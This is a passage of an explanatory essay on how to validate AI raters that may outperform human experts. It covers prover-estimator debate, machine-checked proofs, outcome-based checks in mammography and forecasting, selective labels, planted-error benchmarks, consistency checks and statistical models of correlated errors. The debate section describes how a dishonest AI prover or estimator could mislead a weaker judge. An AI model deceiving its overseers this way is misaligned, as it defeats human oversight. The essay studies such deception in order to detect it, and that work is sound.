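Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the error. It has two AI players, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the case for its answer into a few claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true, and how likely each combination of claims is.
3. The prover picks one claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
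4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The person's verdict settles the last bet.

If the prover bets that a probability is too low, its reward is proportional to:

outcome − estimate

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (Before the last round, the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of claims determine the outcome, so the estimator has to be consistent.) Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If 90% is the right probability, the prover's average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover's average reward can be positive only if it has information that the estimator's probability does not reflect.

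Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the conclusion fails, because one of the ten must be false. The prover cannot reliably gain from these estimates, and it misses a separate reward that it would have received if the estimator had initially agreed with its answer. In the older form of debate, the honest side would have had to identify the false claim.

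Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low using only moderately more computation than the prover. Their proof that an honest prover can win needs further assumptions, the most restrictive of which is stability. An argument is stable if small doubts about its claims create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number.

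For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so *ρ* is 4. With a 2% doubt about each study, the doubt about the majority is at most 8%. In a 20-step proof where any error is fatal, *ρ* is 20, and a 2% doubt about each step can add up to 40%.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat an honest prover by spreading its doubt across many steps. It could give each of 20 true steps a 98% chance while giving the whole proof only 60%. The prover would gain just 0.02 by betting on any one step, too little to make up for the low probability the estimator gave the conclusion. The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than for long chains of deduction.

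An honest prover must also have the right answer for every claim in its argument, and the person must judge the last claim correctly. Each split must produce only a few claims, because each additional claim multiplies the proven limit on the estimator's computation by about eight.

An honest prover with only an unstable argument loses along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, which is reasonable when the aim is to avoid training a model to deceive. But someone using the method to validate an AI rater would count some of the rater's correct ratings as mistakes. The guarantees also concern average rewards over many questions. They give developers reason to expect that training will favor correct answers, but they don't ensure the right verdict on any one disputed case.

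In a comment on the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes's concern had always been how to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a method that rejects both does not solve that problem. Irving and others involved agreed that experiments were a priority. An earlier version of the main theorem also relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the co-authors later found and corrected.

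The first attempt to train models with this method is weak evidence about whether it works. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on reading-comprehension questions, and most of their results came from a model with one billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often produced claims barely related to the question. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But the prover barely changed during training, and they acknowledge that the models were small and that they did not test obfuscated arguments. A capable prover might behave quite differently.

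### Proofs that a machine can check

For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, verify each step of a proof and confirm that the steps together establish the stated theorem. This avoids both the accumulating false alarms and the gaps between correct steps.

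Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. An internal Anthropic model has since produced a Lean version in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that this version is 13 million lines long. A human checker who wrongly objected to only one line in a million would almost certainly reject it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Alpöge released the argument as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Two organizations that work on Lean reviewed the code and confirmed the proof, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

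No expert has to check the steps of such a proof, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem expresses what people wanted to know. That judgment is fairly easy for a famous conjecture with an agreed definition and much harder for software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program many different inputs, into mathematical specifications and proved that code at 239 entry points met them. Rocq checked the proofs. The project found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

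Anthropic stresses that the guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. For example, an image decoder that turned every picture black could still meet a specification that it must never crash. Claude wrote the specifications as well as the proofs, so anyone relying on the result has to check that the specifications are right. That is far less work than reading the proofs, but it requires knowing what the software should do.

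For some tasks, people can write a single rule that covers many specifications. In Theorem's *lf-lean* project, which translated material from Rocq into Lean, people defined once how to generate the specification for each translation, and machines checked the rest. This saves a lot of human work, but a mistake in the rule could affect every translation.

The proof may also describe something slightly different from the program that people use. Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in Lean but do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to read the Lean statements to find out.

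### Easy to check, or impossible to divide

An adjudicator can sometimes check a case without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output. In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample with three variables. Its determinant is always −2, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0).

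The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why finding such a map by brute force was so unlikely. For the determinant of a map like this to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must vanish, far more than the number anyone could adjust. Yet a student can confirm the result by calculating the determinant and substituting the three inputs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a machine-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated the day of the announcement. If an AI rater had called the conjecture false and a leading algebraist had called it true, an adjudicator far less able than either could have settled the dispute the same day.

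No calculation can settle how important the counterexample is. A journal could divide that judgment into separate scores for originality and usefulness, but each score would still require expertise, and the journal would have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose two raters agree that a paper deserves 9 out of 10 for rigor and 4 for originality. If one rater weights the scores equally, the paper gets 6.5. If the other counts originality as three-quarters of the total, it gets 5.25. When the journal accepts papers that score at least 6, these raters disagree about whether to publish even though they agree on both scores.

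## Can later outcomes settle who was right?

Later outcomes can settle some disagreements between an AI rater and a human reviewer. Suppose the health website's AI rater and its fact-checker disagree about a claim that a drug now in its final trial will reduce heart attacks. Each records a judgment, and the website seals both records so that nobody can revise them. A year later, the trial's result provides the reference label. Anyone who can read the result can then check both judgments, even if they know less than the AI rater.

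Checking raters against later outcomes works because knowing facts hidden from a model is the one advantage over it that does not shrink as models become more capable, and some hidden facts eventually become known to everyone. Outcomes also become known for cases on which the raters agreed, which exposes errors they shared. People still have to decide beforehand which event will count and by what date, which is difficult. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

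### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast cancer screening is the best-developed example of checking judgments against later outcomes. A radiologist who calls a mammogram normal is in effect predicting that no cancer will appear before the next screening. Cancers that do appear between screenings, called "interval cancers", show some of what radiologists missed.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the riskiest mammograms, and one read the rest. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard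 double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The first row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

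The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers narrowly met their goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which would favor using it even if the interval cancer rates were equal.

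The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably have counterparts in the other group that had not surfaced within two years. Some of those will surface later, and others might never cause harm. Every extra detection raises sensitivity, but two years of outcomes can't show which were useful.

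MASAI also differs from the sealed design because the radiologists saw the AI's marks. It compares two ways of organizing the work and doesn't show who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed. An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to showing this. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader.

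### People and AI forecasting the same events

Forecasting tournaments use sealed judgments on individual questions, and they now show people and AI nearly level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus calculates the bots' score on each question as:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

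If the bots gave the actual outcome 80% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score about 13 points. A lead of 0.26 points for the professionals is equivalent to always giving the actual outcome 70.2% when the bots gave it 70%. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which is like giving the actual outcome 70% when the bots gave it 57%.

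Individual results still favored people slightly. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, although Wilson notes that the professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

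In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. This comparison is weaker because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions. It therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Institute itself warns becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in selling superforecasters' predictions, rightly objects in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters normally work in teams and update often, whereas those in the comparison had worked largely alone.

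Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on the benchmark correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A rater that copies a good source will often be right, and its answers will deserve a high score when checked against outcomes. But that score is weak evidence of how well the rater would do on a question with no market to copy. Validating a rater against outcomes therefore requires controlling what it can see before it answers.

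### A faster answer from the laboratory

Researchers can test a model's answer in a laboratory instead of waiting for events to show whether it was right. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, while specialized models supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks and helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava then tested the candidates, so people could count the successes without knowing more about proteins than GPT-6.2. Of the 322 candidates tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with between 1 and 18 hits per target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

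The success rate alone is weak evidence of how good the designer is. When GPT-6.2 redesigned parts of antibodies that already bound to their target, 70% of the 182 new versions still bound to it. An earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a higher rate than 10.9%, but OpenAI cautions, according to Infobae, that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding.

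To validate an AI rater, a laboratory could have the rater and a biochemist each estimate how likely each of the same 322 candidates is to bind, before anyone makes them. The laboratory could then pair each candidate that bound with each one that did not, and count how often each rater had given the higher probability to the one that bound. A rater who gave every candidate the same low probability would score zero on this test. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure, because a rater who answered "no" every time would be right 89% of the time.

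### How many cases it takes

Cases on which both raters give the same answer add equally to both scores, so only the disputed cases show which rater is better. If the raters are equally accurate, each should win about half of the disputes. Suppose the AI rater really wins 60%. A standard calculation gives the number of disputes needed for an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

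*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

At the worked example's dispute rate of 23%, the website would need about 840 cases to get 194 disputes. If only one case in ten reaches a clear outcome within the year, it would need about 8,400.

| AI rater's share of disputes won | Disputes needed | Cases, if all reach an outcome | Cases, if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
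| 55% | about 780 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 840 | 8,400 |
| 70% | 47 | 200 | 2,000 |

A model can easily rate 8,400 claims, but a fact-checker who spends two minutes on each would need 280 hours. Less checking is needed when the AI rater is much more accurate. In the worked example it wins 82.6% of disputes, which fewer than 20 disputes would be enough to detect. Winning 60% of disputes at a 23% dispute rate corresponds to an accuracy gap of only 4.6 points, so a website that only needs to know whether the AI rater is much better can use far fewer cases.

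The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Two hundred predictions that all depend on the same election are much closer to one case than to 200.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain the "selective labels" problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, so the cases with outcomes are not a fair sample of all cases. The problem takes its name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues also addressed it in 2018. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit, child welfare and content moderation.

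Selective labels are a particular problem when comparing an AI rater with a person. Suppose a hospital takes a biopsy only when the doctor suspects disease. The biopsy settles the disagreement when the doctor suspects disease and the AI rater finds none. But cases that only the AI rater flags get no biopsy, so those warnings go untested, even though they may be where the AI rater is better than the doctor.

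Missing outcomes can leave it very uncertain how often the AI rater was right. Suppose 40 of 100 disputes reach an outcome, and the AI rater was right in 28 of those, or 70%. It could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the other 60, so its true share across all 100 disputes could be anywhere from 28% to 88%.

Statisticians can narrow such a range by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker may have seen something that the records don't contain. It obtains a single estimate only under two further conditions: among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is observed must be unrelated to what the outcome is, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. The first condition fails if, for example, a doctor orders a biopsy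 because a patient looks unwell but doesn't record that reason.

Another correction fills in some missing outcomes from the experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. If every doctor would clear a certain kind of patient, for example, the analyst records that patient as healthy. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose this in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, arguing that standard adjustments often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. In simulations with different amounts of shared bias among the experts, a version tested in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) did best in every case except its known failure mode. For an AI rater that may have overtaken the experts, though, this correction assumes the experts are right where they are consistent, when they may instead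 share a mistake that the outcomes were supposed to reveal.

Collecting the missing outcomes is safer. In ScreenTrustCAD, mammograms that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a panel discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Cases flagged only by the AI could therefore be followed up, although the panel could still dismiss them. A protein laboratory could go further and synthesize a random sample of the designs its filters rejected. Random sampling is harder to justify when it means performing unnecessary biopsies or releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

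### Bad luck, side effects and poor proxies

A good judgment can still turn out badly. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women who later developed interval cancers. Even in retrospect, they found no sign of cancer in 82 of the 119 cases, so more than two-thirds of these apparent failures may not have been mistakes. But that conclusion depends on what radiologists can see, and a better reader might have found signs of cancer in those 82.

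Asking for probabilities instead of yes/no answers helps, but only if the scoring takes the size of each error into account. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of relapse. The AI rater says 70% and the doctor says 90%. Whenever the patient relapses, the doctor was closer, so the doctor wins 70% of such disputes while being the worse judge. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), corrects this. Lower scores are better:

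- AI rater: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- Doctor: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

Similarly, in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the overall scores were almost level because the bots often won by larger margins.

Luck increases the number of disputes needed. If outcomes favor the rater with the better judgment only 80% of the time, an AI rater that judges better in 60% of disputes will appear to do so in 56%. Detecting that smaller advantage takes about 540 disputes, compared with 194 if outcomes always favored the better judgment.

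Ratings can also change the outcomes used to test them. If an AI rater warns that a bridge design will fail and the engineers strengthen it, the bridge stands and the warning looks false. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which analyzes the use of outcomes as labels for algorithms, attributes this problem to the fact that we can observe only the outcome of the decision someone actually made. Keeping the ratings sealed prevents the problem, but few people would withhold a credible warning about a bridge or a tumor. The MASAI trial avoided withholding warnings by randomizing who received AI-supported reading, but it therefore measured the effect of using the AI rather than the accuracy of its individual judgments.

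Many outcomes are also proxies for what people care about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested them again. A rater that has learned where the police patrol most could predict arrests better than a judge without predicting crime any better. Unlike bad luck, this error doesn't average out over more cases. The protein tests have the same weakness. A protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*.

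### Can early results replace late ones?

By the time an outcome is known, the model that made the judgment may be obsolete. The final results of the MASAI trial appeared almost five years after the first women enrolled. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara, and researchers have since studied version 2.1.

One solution is to run the new model on old cases whose outcomes are known. This works well for stored mammograms. It is riskier for public events, because the new model's training data may include the outcome. Forecasters therefore have to restrict the model to information from before the event. Another option is to use an early indicator, a quick measurement that stands in for the late outcome.

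An early indicator can replace a late outcome only if raters that do better on the indicator also do better on the outcome, including new raters that may work differently. A correlation between the two in past cases is not enough to establish this. The mammography studies contain one success and one failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives MASAI's interim results for the first 80,033 women, which showed 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The final count of interval cancers was lower with AI support, though the percentage difference was smaller and much more uncertain.

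*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of Transpara on old mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% with the older version. With only the first pair of figures, a reader would have concluded that the newer version was clearly better at finding cancer. But cancers found at screening are largely those that radiologists already recognize, so a model can score better on them by matching radiologists more closely, without getting any better at finding what they miss. Finding what radiologists miss is the ability that matters for a rater that may have overtaken them.

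Forecasting is a more encouraging case. ForecastBench normally waits 50 days before ranking a system, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that reliable estimates take about that long. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems after about ten days, using only questions about data series such as stock prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected that superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgment about unusual events. By July, one AI system ranked above superforecasters on the market questions too. The early results pointed in the right direction, but it would have been wrong at the time to treat them as proof of parity on both kinds of question.

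Some early indicators are AI judgments too. Before the laboratory work on GPT-6.2's proteins, specialized software predicted whether each design would fold as intended. Those predictions are useful for choosing candidates, but using them in place of laboratory results would mean validating one AI model against another whose errors also need measuring.

A team that uses an early indicator should keep collecting late outcomes for some cases and check whether both still rank raters in the same order. The check matters most once developers start training models on the indicator, because a model can then learn to raise its score without improving the outcome.

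### Judgments that no event will settle

No later event will show whether an essay deserved a 65, whether a comment was toxic or whether a reviewer's criticism was significant. These judgments apply standards that people set and have to interpret. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after an AI review. A follow-up study could try, but if it counted how many papers journals later accepted, its results would depend on the judgment of more reviewers.

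Questions about what would have happened otherwise are even harder to settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police funding would affect crime. If a city never cuts funding, there is no outcome to check. If it does, we can observe the crime rate that follows, but not the rate the city would have had with its old budget. Randomized trials can answer some of these questions for groups, but seldom for a single city or patient.

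An AI rater's record on questions that events settle is only indirect evidence of its accuracy on other questions. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts.

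## What can be measured when no answer is trusted?

Suppose the health website has to validate an AI rater on questions that no event will settle and that no available expert answers more reliably than the rater. The website can't measure the rater's accuracy directly, but it can still learn something about the rater's errors. It can plant errors and count how many the rater catches, look for contradictions among the rater's judgments, or compare several raters with one another. All of these methods leave some errors undetected.

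### Planted errors

Planted errors remain useful here because they can be scored without an adjudicator. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used them to test how well AI raters judge plans for machine-learning experiments. An AI model wrote up the plan of an experiment from a published paper, then made a second version with one methodological flaw, such as tuning a method on the data meant for testing it. The edit typically changed about 2% of the text. AI raters saw both versions and picked the one they judged sounder, then chose again with the order reversed.

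The two best models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, chose the sound version in both orders on 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs. Random guessing would score 25%. Fable 5's score includes Opus 5's answers for the 7.8% of pairs that Fable 5 declined. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time when each order counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound version first.

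AI raters normally judge one piece of work at a time, and this proved harder. When Opus 5 scored each version separately, it rated the sound one higher in 68.8% of 1,000 sampled pairs, counting ties as half. Random scores would give 50%. The models often identified the flaw but judged it acceptable. One accepted a leak of information into the training data because the plan disclosed it.

These figures are hard to compare with the 96% detection rate on clinical trial papers, where the planted flaws were of well-known types. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had found easy, which lowers the scores. Some of the planted flaws were also not real flaws. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Of the checked pairs that three strong models had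 all failed, only 66% were valid.

Those verdicts depended on human judgment too. The reviewers first chose the version they thought was sounder, without knowing which contained the planted flaw, and in 73 pairs they preferred the flawed one. After reading a description of the flaw, they accepted it as real and serious in 46 of the 73. Some reviewers had surely overlooked a real problem, but a convincing description could also have persuaded them.

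Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. In *Tampered ML*, each plan had a single added flaw and a matched version that drew attention to it, whereas a real plan may have several weaknesses that matter only in combination, so Ebadian and colleagues regard their accuracies as optimistic. Real errors have also usually survived the author's own checks. In addition, people can plant only errors that they, or the model they use, can think of. Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws in *Tampered ML* and checked that a reader could detect them from the text, so the benchmark is unlikely to contain flaws that Opus 4.6 could not recognize.

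If a team uses the catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain, the estimate will be too low when the rater catches real errors less often than planted ones. Suppose an AI rater catches 90% of planted errors and finds 45 real ones. If it catches real errors at the same rate, there are 50 in total and it has missed 5. If it catches only 60% of real errors, there are 75 and it has missed 30.

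Planted errors can also test the adjudicator. The website could take claims with well-established answers, reverse the AI rater's verdicts on them, and mix them in with the physician's ordinary disputes. The share of false verdicts she accepts would show how much she defers to the AI rater, which the ordinary scores cannot measure.

### Contradictory judgments

A team that knows none of the correct answers can sometimes still show that a rater has made a mistake. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the rater's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

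In one test, GPT-3.5 read a defendant's criminal record and decided whether to grant bail. It denied bail to one defendant, then granted it when the researchers added another crime to the record. Even people who disagree about whether this defendant deserved bail can tell that at least one of the decisions is wrong, because another crime can't strengthen the case for release. The contradiction doesn't show which decision is wrong. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself in this way in 78 of 1,560 cases.

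The method also works on systems that are far better than any person, such as the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed drastically when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board, although this made no difference to the game. Such large contradictions were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

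Contradictions give a minimum error rate. In *Tampered ML*, Opus 4.6 changed its choice when the order changed on 871 of the 1,858 pairs. If one version of each pair is sounder, exactly one of the two choices was wrong each time, so at least

871 / (2 × 1,858) ≈ 23%

of its choices were wrong. Anyone could have worked this out without knowing which plans contained the flaws. According to the benchmark's labels, the actual error rate was about 34%. The difference comes from pairs where Opus 4.6 chose the flawed version both times, and reversing the order cannot expose those.

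Consistent judgments don't show that a rater is accurate. A rater that denied bail to everyone would pass the bail test. Developers can also improve a model's consistency on one check without improving it on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. Large contradictions between different wordings of the same question did not fall (12.5% before, 17.3% after).

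### Estimating how many flaws two reviewers missed

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 flaws in a long document, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If they also found half of all the flaws, then their 30 are half of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The reviewers found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

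The estimate assumes that a flaw the first reviewer found is no easier for the second reviewer to find than any other flaw. Suppose the document contains 100 flaws, of which 40 are too subtle for either reviewer to see. Of the other 60, the first reviewer finds two-thirds and the second finds half, independently. Their lists again have 40 and 30 flaws with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60, but 50 flaws remain unfound instead of the 10 that the estimate implies.

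False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 10 of the flaws that only the first reviewer reported are not real, the same calculation with that reviewer's 30 real flaws gives 45. The estimate is therefore not even a reliable minimum unless someone can confirm the flaws.

AI raters do miss the same things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine answered wrongly on 51 of 1,000 items. If the models had made errors independently at their individual rates, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the 51 items may be ambiguous rather than wrongly answered, but comparing the models' answers would not have revealed a problem with any of these items. Estimating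 the number of flaws in a paper from two AI reviews would probably give a particularly low figure, because AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms much more often than human reviewers do.

### Inferring accuracy from patterns of agreement

The answers of three or more raters are enough to estimate each rater's accuracy, under one strong assumption. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Medical researchers use similar models to evaluate diagnostic tests when they have no perfect test for comparison.

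Suppose three raters mark claims as false or not false. Let *π* be the share of claims that are really false, *sᵢ* the chance that rater *i* flags a false claim, and *uᵢ* the chance that rater *i* flags a true one. The chance that all three flag a claim is:

*π* *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − *π*) *u*₁*u*₂*u*₃

For a rater who does not flag the claim, 1 − *s* replaces *s* and 1 − *u* replaces *u*. Three raters can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, as many as the model has unknowns. The computation described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) uses the current estimates of the raters' error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

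Multiplying the chances is justified only if the raters' errors are independent given whether the claim is true. If two AI raters share errors, the method can make an accurate human look wrong.

For example, suppose a human is right 90% of the time and two AI raters are each right 80% of the time, with every rater equally accurate on true and false claims. The human's errors are independent of the AI raters' errors, so the human agrees with each AI rater 74% of the time. If *A* is the agreement rate between the two AI raters, the method estimates the human's accuracy *h* from:

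(2*h* − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1)² / (2*A* − 1)

| | True accuracy | Estimate if the AI raters' errors are independent (*A* = 68%) | Estimate if they share most errors (*A* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Each AI rater | 80% | 80% | 95% |

In the last column, the AI raters are no more accurate than before. They are wrong together on 15% of claims instead of 4%, and the method counts their shared errors as evidence that they are right. Both AI raters contradict the human on 21% of claims, and the human is right on 64% of those. If true and false claims are equally common, the method puts the odds against the human on each of these claims at about 97 to 1.

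Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found the same kind of distortion in simulated medical data. They generated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence usually overestimated the share of ill patients that these two tests detected, typically by 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40. It also tended to underestimate the specificity of the two independent tests.

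The standard statistical checks for shared errors often flagged the wrong tests. The most common check identified the correct pair in 12% of the simulations and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%. An analyst who relied on it could conclude that the independent raters were the ones who shared mistakes.

Newer statistical models allow for shared errors, but they need other assumptions. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether they exist, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. In their simulations, though, the analyst knew that one test was independent of the others. That assumption may fail if a website treats its human rater as the independent one, because AI models learn from human writing and may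 have picked up the same mistakes.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the quality of a piece of work from other things that influence several AI raters at once, such as its length. Their method reduced errors by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. It normally assumes that quality is the strongest influence the raters share, so if every rater strongly preferred long answers, it could mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this assumption is in doubt, but that requires trusting the human ratings.

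Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how AI raters' errors are related, the raters' answers are compatible with any share of false claims from 0% to 100%. The raters might answer in the same pattern whether a claim is true or false, in which case their answers contain no information about the truth. The answers alone cannot rule this out, however many raters there are or however often they agree.

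Outside information about the raters' error rates narrows the possible range for the share of claims that are false. Suppose an AI panel flags 30% of claims, and earlier tests have established that it flags at least 80% of false claims and passes at least 90% of true ones. Then at most 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% of the claims are false, and at least (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/0.90 ≈ 22% are. This calculation requires correct answers for the earlier tests, and the panel must be as accurate on the new claims as it was on the old ones.

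### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

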